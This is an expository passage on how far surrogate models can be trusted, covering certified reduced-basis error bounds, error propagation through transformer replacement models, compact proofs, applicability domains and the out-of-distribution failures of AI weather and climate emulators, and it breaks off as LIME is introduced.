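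### From an unsatisfied equation to an error bound

Rozza, Huynh and Patera (2008), in *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation*, describe the certified reduced-basis method for problems such as heat conduction and the deformation of elastic solids. Suppose an engineer wants the temperature of a part for many different values of its material properties. A finite element program divides the part into small pieces and turns the physics into a large system of linear equations,

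$$A(\mu)\,u(\mu) = f$$

where $\mu$ holds the material properties, $u$ the temperatures at all the points and $f$ the heat supplied.

The engineer first solves the full system for a few values of $\mu$. These solutions, the snapshots, supply the patterns in the columns of $V$. For a new $\mu$, the surrogate's answer is a mixture of them, $u_N = Vq$, and the weights $q$ come from projecting the equations onto the same patterns:

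$$V^{\top}A(\mu)V\,q = V^{\top}f$$

This answer satisfies the full equations only along the directions in $V$. The part left over is the residual, $r = f - A u_N$. Since $f = Au$, the residual equals $A(u-u_N)$, the matrix applied to the unknown error. Let $\alpha$, the stability constant, be the smallest factor by which $A$ can multiply the length of any vector. Then $\lVert r\rVert \ge \alpha\lVert u-u_N\rVert$, and so

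$$\lVert u-u_N\rVert \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\alpha}$$

Nothing on the right-hand side requires the full solution.

A system of two equations illustrates the bound. Let $A = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,1+m)$ and $f=(1,1)$, with a single parameter $m$. At $m=0$ the full solution is $(1,1)$, which becomes the only basis vector. At $m=1$ the surrogate's answer must therefore have the form $c\,(1,1)$. Projecting the equations onto $(1,1)$ gives $3c=2$, so the answer is $(2/3,\,2/3)$. The residual is $(1,1)-(2/3,\,4/3)=(1/3,\,-1/3)$, which has length 0.471. The stability constant is the smaller diagonal entry, 1, so the bound is also 0.471. The full solution is $(1,\,1/2)$, so the true error is 0.373. The bound is valid, though 26% larger than the true error, and computing it did not require the full solution at $m=1$.

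Without the stability constant, the residual can greatly understate the error. At $m=-0.9$ the second equation becomes $0.1\,u_2 = 1$, so even a large error in $u_2$ produces only a small residual. The residual has length 1.16, but the true error is 8.22. Dividing the residual by the stability constant, now 0.1, gives a valid error bound of 11.6.

Engineers often want one output rather than the full state. When $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and the output is $f^{\top}u$, Rozza and colleagues show that the surrogate never overestimates the output and underestimates it by at most $\lVert r\rVert^2/\alpha$. At $m=1$ the surrogate's output is 1.333 and the bound is 0.222, so the true output must lie between 1.333 and 1.556, and its actual value is 1.5.

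### Making the bound cheap and using it to choose snapshots

Calculating the residual directly would mean working with the full matrix at every new parameter. Engineers avoid this when $A(\mu)$ is a sum of fixed matrices with weights that depend on $\mu$. In the example, $A$ is the identity plus $m$ times $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, so the squared length of the residual is a simple formula in $m$ and $c$:

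$$\lVert r\rVert^2 = 2 - 2c(2+m) + c^2\big(1+(1+m)^2\big)$$

At $m=1$ and $c=2/3$ this gives $2/9$, the square of 0.471. In a real problem, the engineer calculates the coefficients of such a formula once and stores them. Calculating the bound at a new parameter then takes the same time whether the full system has a thousand unknowns or a million.

Calculating the stability constant exactly takes a lot of computation, but any positive number below it also gives a valid error bound. Rozza and colleagues calculate the constant exactly at a few parameter values, then solve a small optimisation problem to find a guaranteed lower bound on it at any other value.

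Engineers also use the bound to choose snapshots, in a procedure called greedy selection. Starting from one snapshot, the engineer calculates the bound at thousands of candidate parameters, solves the full system only where the bound is largest, adds that solution to the basis and repeats. In the example, the bound with one basis vector is $\sqrt{2}\,m/(2+m)$. If $m$ can range from 0 to 3, the bound is largest at $m=3$, where it is 0.849. The full solution there is $(1,\,1/4)$. Every solution is a mixture of this vector and $(1,1)$, so the surrogate built from both is exact.

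Rozza and colleagues tested the method on a square made of nine blocks. The conductivities of eight blocks could vary independently, each between a tenth and ten times that of the ninth.

| Snapshots | Largest bound on the output error | Average ratio of bound to true error | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 7.6 | 37 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 12 | 62 |
| 40 | 0.0012 | 14 | 73 |
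| 50 | 0.0001 | 10 | 58 |

In this problem the bound is at most 100 times the true error, because the largest allowed conductivity is 100 times the smallest. Even a bound ten times too large is useful here, since ten more snapshots reduce it about tenfold. In another problem, a three-dimensional elastic block with 26,952 unknowns, a surrogate with 22 snapshots returned an output and its bound about 500 times faster than the full solver, although Rozza and colleagues think a better full solver would reduce this advantage. Preparing the surrogate took as much computation as 54 full solutions.

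Error bounds get worse when the quantity of interest is the effect of a small change. In another test, the engineers estimated the energy released as a crack grows by taking the difference between the outputs at two crack lengths 0.01 apart and dividing it by 0.01. The two outputs could err in opposite directions, so the bound on the energy is 100 times the sum of the two output bounds. The error bars were too wide with 15 snapshots but much narrower with 30.

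### What the guarantee depends on

The engineer needs the target's equations to calculate the residual, and also needs a positive lower limit on the stability constant. The guarantee covers only a set of parameters declared in advance. *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014) also assumes a fixed, bounded parameter set and a positive stability constant, along with a matrix that splits into fixed parts. Within the declared set, the snapshots do not have to cover every region well, because the engineer recalculates the bound at each new parameter. Poor coverage then shows up as a large bound, whereas a validation sample provides only evidence that poorly covered regions are rare.

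These conditions are harder to meet outside the simplest problems. In acoustics, the stability constant falls towards zero near a resonance, so the bound becomes very large. In 2008, rigorous bounds for the nonlinear Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow were complicated and allowed very few parameters, and there were none to cite for nonlinearities that are not polynomials.

Problems that run for a long time are also difficult. Suppose each time step can multiply an existing error by $K$ and adds a new error of at most $\delta$. After $n$ steps the bound is

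$$\delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$$

When heat spreads through a solid, temperature differences shrink, so $K$ is below 1 and the bound never exceeds $\delta/(1-K)$. But if $K=1.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is 0.016 after 10 steps and 138 after 100. *Two Ways to Treat Time in Reduced Basis* (2016) compares stepping through time with treating time as one more dimension, which turns the whole history into a single system of equations. The second method avoids multiplying a bound at every step, but if the physical system amplifies small disturbances, the single system will have a small stability constant.

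The guarantee also does not cover errors in the full system. For the elastic block, a coarse mesh with 6,315 unknowns gave an output about 9% different from that of a very fine mesh. A surrogate certified to within 0.01% of the coarse mesh's output would still have this 9% error, and a wrong value for the material's stiffness could add to it.

### Carrying errors through a network's layers

A neural network's equations are fully known, since anyone with the weights can write them down. Researchers can therefore calculate a residual for a replacement model at any input. Let $h_\ell$ be the original network's residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ the replacement model's. Write $F_\ell$ for the original layer, including its attention, and $\hat F_\ell$ for the same layer with an ordinary transcoder in place of the MLP. Adding and subtracting $F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$ splits the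 error into two parts:

$$h_\ell - \hat h_\ell = \big[F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - \hat F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})\big]$$

The second bracket is the layer's residual, the mismatch between the original layer and its replacement when both receive the replacement model's own state. Call its length $\delta_\ell$. The first bracket is the original layer's response to an error from earlier layers. A layer has Lipschitz constant $K_\ell$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than that factor. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the bound on the error after layer $\ell$, then

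$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Both models start from the same tokens, so $\varepsilon_0=0$, and after $L$ layers

$$\varepsilon_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\delta_\ell\prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L}K_j$$

Every later layer can multiply an error made earlier, just as every later time step could in the physical problem.

With 17 layers and a residual of 0.01 at each, the final bound is 0.17 if every $K$ is 1, but 1,311 if every $K$ is 2. A constant of 2 is plausible because an MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Even an MLP with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give the combined step a constant of 2, before counting attention.

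To guarantee that the replacement model chooses the same next token, the error in every token's score must be less than half the gap between the top two scores. If only two tokens are plausible and the network gives one of them 80% probability, the gap is 1.4, so the limit is 0.7. A bound of 1,311 would be far too large, even if the step from the residual stream to the scores did not enlarge it.

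Such bounds are usually far above the true error because they use the worst case at every layer, even when those worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose one layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of the whole network would solve this problem, but it is computationally hard.

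*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how severe the problem is for transformers. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues modified the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to $10^{264}$. Yet the largest activation in that model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, and they conclude that it operates far from the worst case. Researchers can measure how quickly errors actually grow over the layers, but the measurements cover only the disturbances they try.

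A bound at a single input would also save no computation, because calculating the residuals requires running every original MLP. In a reduced-basis problem, by contrast, calculating the residual takes far less computation than the full solution. A bound over a whole set of prompts or internal changes would be useful, but it requires finding the largest possible residual over the set. For heat conduction, a stored formula lets us do this quickly, but there is no obvious equivalent for an MLP and a transcoder. JumpReLU makes the problem harder still, because a feature's activation jumps at its threshold, so a tiny change of input can change the transcoder's output abruptly.

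### Proving a network's accuracy from an explanation

The closest counterpart to a certified reduced basis is a compact proof, which uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy over a whole set of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. They trained the networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 16.8 million or so possible inputs are few enough to run them all, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

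The explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The networks also contain parts that play no role in this explanation, such as the effect of a number's position. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by removing such parts or replacing them with typical values. A proof has to assume the values that would most favor a wrong answer, and it can count an input as correct only if the network would still get it right.

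Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees. One intermediate strategy uses the fact that attention averages its inputs. If a network is correct on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on the larger set of sequences that combine them, so the proof has far fewer cases to check.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations, approximately | Guaranteed accuracy |
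|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group these cases | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more.

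The last two rows differ in how they handle worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the network's margin is the sum of two terms, $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ can be 0 or 10, so the margin is always 0. Minimizing each term separately saves time but gives a lower bound of $0 + (-10) = -10$, because it uses a different $y$ in each term. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of $y$ from one term into the other before taking the minimums, which removes most of this gap.

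Gross and colleagues could not always find such a repair. One matrix in their networks, which determines how much attention each number receives, has one component about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only that component introduces little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When they simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy guarantee was trivial. This happened inside a single layer, so the difficulty does not come only from depth. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network do not build up.

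The guarantees do carry some information about the explanation. Among proofs of the same length that kept only the strongest component, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher in networks where that component was more dominant, and the explanation therefore more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing any mechanistic explanation because they favor both accuracy and simplicity. Both are needed, since running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, and an empty proof is as short as possible but guarantees nothing.

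*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to choose between rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. As Barez and colleagues recount, one team had explained such networks using representation theory. Another had argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which divide a group into equal parts. The 2024 paper argues that both were incomplete. Its own explanation produced tighter guarantees from shorter proofs, which is better evidence than a plausible description, though still only for small networks trained on one task.

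### Building proofs from a trained surrogate

In these studies, researchers had to write proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a surrogate that uses one set of sparse features to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. The proof uses the layer-by-layer recursion above. At each layer, it must also bound the error from treating interacting features separately.

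For example, suppose two features contribute 3 and $-2$ to the same neuron. The neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2)=1$, but a proof that uses only the larger contribution predicts 3, an error of 2. If the smaller contribution were $-0.1$, the error would be only 0.1. The proof is therefore tighter when one feature dominates each neuron.

In a crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. With one such penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Researchers can train a surrogate to be easier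 to reason about, much as greedy selection uses the error bound to build a better basis.

The bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still vacuous for the full model, meaning they guarantee nothing useful. The method also does not fully handle attention and normalisation, which an automatic proof for a large language model would have to do across many more layers.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of bounding the worst case. In the 17-layer example with every $K$ equal to 1, unrelated errors would typically total about 0.04, compared with 0.17 in the worst case. Such an estimate could be much more useful than a vacuous bound, but it would no longer rule out rare inputs on which the errors add up to far more.

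### Bounding differences in internal computation

Even a tight bound on a replacement model's output error would not show whether it computes its outputs the way the network does. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say a promising direction for future work is to bound how far the two internal computations can differ, given the replacement model's reconstruction accuracy.

Reconstruction accuracy alone cannot provide this limit. The absolute value of a number $x$ equals both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$, but only the first formula has a unit that is active for negative $x$. If one formula were the network and the other its surrogate, the reconstruction error would be zero, but a description of the surrogate's units would be wrong about the network's.

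The layer-by-layer recursion would help with part of this, because it bounds the difference between the two residual streams after every layer as well as at the output. It would not cover the computation inside each MLP, which the transcoder replaces. Bounding that would require defining which internal quantities in the two models correspond and which changes to them should have the same effect.

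## Finding the range of inputs over which a surrogate can be trusted

The guarantee on a certified reduced-basis surrogate covers a set of parameters that the engineer declares in advance. Most surrogates have no such guarantee, but their users must still decide which inputs the evidence covers. Engineers and toxicologists have developed ways to mark this boundary. Other researchers have tested surrogates beyond it and found that some did well while others failed without any sign of trouble.

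### Validation domain and application domain

In the early 2000s William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, distinguished a model's validation domain from its application domain. The validation domain is the range of inputs over which people have compared the model with its target, and the application domain is the range over which they intend to use its conclusions.

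Suppose engineers have compared a simulation of airflow over a wing with wind-tunnel measurements at speeds from 50 to 200 metres per second. For an aircraft that flies at 80 to 150, the application domain is nested inside the validation domain, and the comparisons cover every case of interest. For an aircraft that flies at 150 to 250, the two domains overlap, and conclusions about speeds above 200 are extrapolations. For an aircraft that flies at 600, the domains are disjoint. The engineers have no direct evidence that the simulation is accurate at that speed and can only argue that its equations still hold where shock waves change the flow.

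For a replacement model, the validation domain is the set of prompts on which researchers have compared it with the original network, and the application domain is the set of prompts their conclusion is about. Researchers can test almost any prompt they can write down, but a safety claim usually concerns prompts that nobody has written yet, so part of its application domain is likely to remain untested.

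### Measuring distance from the training data

Toxicologists use statistical models to predict from a compound's structure whether it is poisonous, which reduces the need for animal tests. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for judging whether such a model is fit for regulatory use. One requires a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable.

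A common way to draw the boundary uses leverage, which measures how far a new input is from the training inputs. Let each row of a matrix $X$ describe one training compound by a few numbers, such as its weight and its solubility in fat, with a 1 added for the intercept. The leverage of a new compound $x$ is

$$h(x) = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

If the model has $p$ coefficients and $n$ training compounds, the compounds' leverages add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. Under the usual rule, a compound is outside the domain if its leverage is more than $3p/n$, three times this average.

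Take a straight line fitted at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $5$. It has two coefficients, so the cutoff is $3\times 2/5 = 1.2$, and the leverage is

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x-3)^2}{10}$$

At $x=5$ the value is 0.6. At $x=6$ it is 1.1, so the point counts as inside the domain even though it is beyond all the training data. At $x=7$ it is 1.8, so the point is outside the domain.

The prediction error does not jump at the cutoff. If a straight line is the right model and the measurements have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction error has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$, which is $1.45\sigma$ at $x=6$ and $1.67\sigma$ at $x=7$. But if the target is the curve $x^2$, the best line through the five points is $6x-7$. Its error is at most 2 between $x=1$ and $x=5$ but reaches 7 at $x=6$, even though $x=6$ passes the rule.

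### What a distance can miss

Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it cannot detect a sudden change in the target's behaviour. Suppose the target follows the fitted line everywhere except between 3.4 and 3.6, where its output jumps. The leverage at 3.5 is 0.225, among the lowest possible, and none of the training points would reveal the jump. A language model could similarly answer a request but refuse the same request with one word added.

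Distances are also hard to interpret when there are many inputs. A natural definition of extrapolation is predicting at a point outside the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Now suppose there are 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical new point is about $\sqrt{100}=10$ from the centre. In the direction of that point, the training data have a standard deviation of 1, so even the furthest of a billion training points reaches only about 6. The new point is therefore outside the hull, although it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

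A large language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions. Although they are not independent, nearly every new prompt is probably an extrapolation by this definition. A typical new point in the example would not count as an extrapolation if judged by leverage, because its leverage would be about average and well below the cutoff. Which differences between inputs matter depends on the target, and researchers usually have to learn this by testing.

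### Storms stronger than any in the training data

FourCastNet is a neural network that forecasts the weather in place of a physical simulation. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet could forecast the strongest cyclones after training only on weaker ones.

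Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed from the 1979–2015 training data every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They made a control set of the same size by removing other samples at random. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

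For Hurricane Lee (2023), almost all the control models' forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and stay above 980 hPa for the full five days. They made similar errors across the 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken.

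The same models were about as accurate as the controls on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones. A validation set of ordinary weather would not have revealed a problem, and nothing in the forecasts themselves indicated one.

Checking whether a storm's pressure fell within the training range could also have been misleading. The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had left in storms from outside the tropics, which often reach such pressures. But those storms form differently, and their low pressure is less consistently accompanied by strong winds than in tropical cyclones. Examples of strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. Models trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific still forecast that all 13 storms tested there would intensify, and they did about as well as the fully trained models on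 3 of them.

A later paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), calls this kind of transfer "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers found evidence that the successful models had learned from these storms, but no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. The researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without those storms, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

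The range can also differ between outputs of the same model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that produce many possible forecasts. One of them, FGN, predicted cyclone positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, yet it tended to underestimate peak winds. These models had strong storms in their training data, so the study doesn't show that they can extrapolate. But someone planning an evacuation route could reasonably trust FGN further than someone deciding how strong a sea wall should be.

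### Unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs

A point can be outside the range even if each of its input values is ordinary. Suppose 100 training points have two inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the inputs is 0.9. A model with an intercept and two slopes has a leverage cutoff of $3\times3/100=0.09$. A point two standard deviations above average on both inputs has a leverage of 0.05, which is within the cutoff. A point one standard deviation above average on one input and one below on the other is closer to average on each, but its leverage is 0.21, so it is outside the range.

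Climate emulators have had this problem because carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in ACE2, an emulator of the atmosphere. A version trained on simulations of the past 80 years reproduced the historical climate well. But when researchers warmed the sea by 4 K and left carbon dioxide at its historical level, it predicted that the land would cool. The physical simulation it was meant to copy did not show this cooling.

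A different version was trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the recent concentration of carbon dioxide. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) counts both a stable climate at three times that concentration and a sudden quadrupling as tests outside the training data. The emulator was accurate at three times the concentration, which is between concentrations in its training data. For the sudden quadrupling, the training data included both the starting climate and the new concentration, but never together. The emulator's stratosphere settled into the new climate in less than 15 days, compared with about 60 in the physical simulation, and its rainfall at first dropped about ten times as much as it should have.

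Clark and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training data. They ran the physical simulation nine more times, for five years each, while the sea warmed steadily and carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. They then trained an emulator on a mixture of these and the older kinds of run. Its error in the 4 K test was 0.22 K, and it reproduced the response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Emulators trained on the same total number of simulated years, but without the new runs, were clearly worse. The improved emulator also used less training data than either earlier version, so the variety of combinations of sea temperature and carbon dioxide mattered more than the amount of data.

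The new emulator's range is still limited in time. Clark and colleagues ran it for 1,000 simulated years in each of four stable climates. It remained stable in three, but in the fourth, starting in year 506, the simulated planet warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years for no physical reason. A test of a few decades would almost certainly have missed this.

Surrogates that are similarly accurate within their training range can behave differently outside it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models. Most of them were trained on the weather of 1979–2014, and the researchers used 2015–2024 as a test period. The models generally matched the average climate more closely than a conventional physical model did, although some underestimated recent warming. When the researchers warmed the sea uniformly by 2 K and 4 K, the models' predictions diverged. Nobody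 knows exactly how the climate would respond to this warming, but at least some of the predictions must be wrong because they disagree.

Some of the disagreement may come from choices that hardly matter in the historical climate. Several of the models need a sea temperature at every grid point, so their developers filled in values over land. It was unclear what these values should be outside the historical range, and in the warmer runs one group raised them along with the sea temperatures while others left them unchanged.

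### Emulators that extrapolated well

Jin, Ravlić and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Models for Linear Response*, built emulators that did better outside their training range. The emulators approximate a computationally demanding calculation of how an atomic nucleus responds to a disturbance. The researchers used this calculation to find how easily an electric field distorts a ytterbium-180 nucleus and to find the half-life of nickel-80. For each quantity, they varied two parameters and ran the full calculation at 225 points on a rectangular grid. They trained the emulators on the 121 points in the middle and tested them on the 104 around the edge.

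The structured emulator follows the steps of the full calculation on a much smaller scale. It first predicts the nucleus's response at every energy, as a curve made of a few peaks, and then calculates the quantity of interest from those peaks. The direct emulator predicts that quantity from the two parameters without calculating the response first.

For ytterbium, the emulators' median errors were at most 0.1% on the training points and 0.5% on the test points, and for the half-life, at most 1% and 3%. The two designs differed more in the regions that were hardest to emulate. Where the ytterbium result changes most sharply, the structured emulator was wrong by a few percent and the direct one by about 10%. In one small region, the direct emulator's half-life was wrong by more than 50%. Making the structured emulator larger reduced its test errors. The direct emulator's typical test error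 stayed almost unchanged when it was enlarged, even though its training errors fell, which is a sign of overfitting.

The comparison gives some support to the idea that a surrogate extrapolates well when it copies the target's structure. But the structured emulator was also fitted to more data, since each run supplied a whole curve instead of one number. The direct emulator had some structure too. Its formula depended on the two parameters in the same way as the structured emulator's, which may be why it did as well as it did.

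The extrapolation was also short. The test points extended the range of each parameter by roughly half, and most would pass the leverage rule for a flat plane fitted to the 121 training points. The parameters varied independently across the grid, and apparently no new physical process began at the edge. By contrast, the models that failed on Category 5 cyclones were tested on storms that depended on a process their training data contained only in a weak form.

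### Simplified transformers on new structures

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on neural networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, simplified part of each one using methods that interpretability researchers commonly use, and compared the simplified network with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

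The main task was to close brackets correctly. In a string such as "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket has to be "}", because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. One test set kept the training set's patterns of opening and closing but changed the bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, so that the network could not succeed by looking at just the last few symbols.

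The original networks had two layers. They were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. They appeared to solve the task in two steps. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer. Attention compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each position it can draw on, called the key, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. Two of the simplifications used queries and keys from 1,000 training strings. One kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most, much as a reduced-order model keeps a few patterns. The other sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.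 Another simplification, called one-hot attention, used no data and gave all the weight to the best match.

| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a few directions | Nearly 100% the same predictions, even with four directions | Much less agreement | Less agreement, and less accurate than the original |
| Replace vectors with cluster centres | Close agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement |
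| One-hot attention | Close agreement | Close agreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The simplified networks could therefore make the original seem either worse or better at generalizing than it is. Someone who studied the version with a few directions would underestimate how well the original handles new patterns, while studying the version with one-hot attention would lead them to overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting. This is because the original sometimes attends to the right bracket but also gives too much weight to others, an error that one-hot attention removes.

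The researchers' analysis suggests that the simplified network fails because it loses finer differences that the original uses. These differences account for less of the variation, so they are lost first when a researcher keeps only the strongest directions. One of the strongest directions records whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is often enough on familiar strings but cannot distinguish depth 9 from depth 11. With eight directions, the simplified network made many mistakes at depths 11 and 12, where the original was usually right.

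In a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks to predict the next character of Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Nesting deeper than in training, which had reduced agreement in the earlier task, made no visible difference on Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

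The largest gap was for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying a single head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Friedman and colleagues found evidence that this head was an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The simplification made this copying look less general than it was.

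These networks were small, and the researchers simplified attention, whereas a replacement model keeps the original attention. Transcoders also learn from far more varied text than 1,000 strings. But transcoders could fail in the same way, because a direction that accounts for little of an MLP's output can still matter on an unusual prompt. More data might fix this if the data include such prompts, but it would not fix one-hot attention, where the mismatch comes from the form of the simplification.

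Researchers have done much less of this testing on transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the network's and be badly wrong on other text. They hope to reduce this risk by training on a broad range of text and by making the transcoder match every layer's MLP output instead of only the final answer. The climate results support the first idea, provided the text also has enough variety in its combinations. The structured nuclear emulator, which also had to match an intermediate result, gives some support to the second. A direct test would compare the replacement model with the network on kinds of text that were rare or absent in the transcoders' training data.

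### Declaring a range for a replacement model

The replacement model was visibly out of its range on the scrambled request for password-stealing software, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph for that prompt has a large number of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising, since the transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this prompt.

Researchers could have declared in advance which prompts their replacement model covers. For climate emulators, Schmidt and colleagues recommend starting with the specific problem, then choosing the inputs, the region and time span, and the measures of success. For a replacement model, the problem might be finding which parts of a request make Haiku refuse to write malicious software. The range of prompts would then have to include the ways people actually make such requests, including disguised ones.

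The declaration would need separate results for each kind of text, because high overall agreement could hide a failure on a rare kind, such as scrambled requests. It would also need results for combinations, because good agreement on plainly worded harmful requests and on scrambled harmless ones would not establish that the surrogate is reliable on scrambled harmful ones. ACE2 failed in a similar way when a cool climate occurred together with a high level of carbon dioxide, although its training data included each separately.

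Length also matters, because a replacement model that matches the network on the next token of a short prompt might drift away from it over a long conversation, as the climate emulator did after five centuries. If the conclusion is about the effect of changing the network's internal state, the range has to cover the size and location of those changes as well as the prompts.

Finally, users need a way to tell when a new prompt is out of range. An obvious candidate is the share of a graph's influence that comes from error nodes. It has an advantage over leverage because it measures how far the transcoders' outputs differed from the network's MLP outputs. The researchers would have to choose a cutoff and check on separate prompts that explanations below it are more accurate than those above it.

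A low share would still not be enough. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph does not show this. An induction head does this matching through attention, which the graph treats as fixed, so the omission does not show up in the error nodes. The declared range would therefore have to exclude questions about why the model attends to particular words, even on prompts that the transcoders reproduce well.

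For the scrambled request, researchers can still conclude that Haiku refused and that features related to refusal were active when it began to reply. They cannot use the graph to tell which words caused the refusal or whether Haiku recognised the disguised request as it would a plain one.

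## Judging a surrogate fitted around a single input

A simple surrogate that is wrong over most of a black box's range can still be accurate near one input. LIME and the local replacement model both rely on this, so their users need to know how far from that input the surrogate stays accurate. LIME is ten years old, and researchers have tested it much more than the local replacement model. Most of the problems they found come from how LIME chooses the inputs on which it compares the surrogate with the black box.

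### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. Suppose a classifier judges whether film reviews are positive, and someone wants to know why it gave one review a high score. LIME takes five steps:

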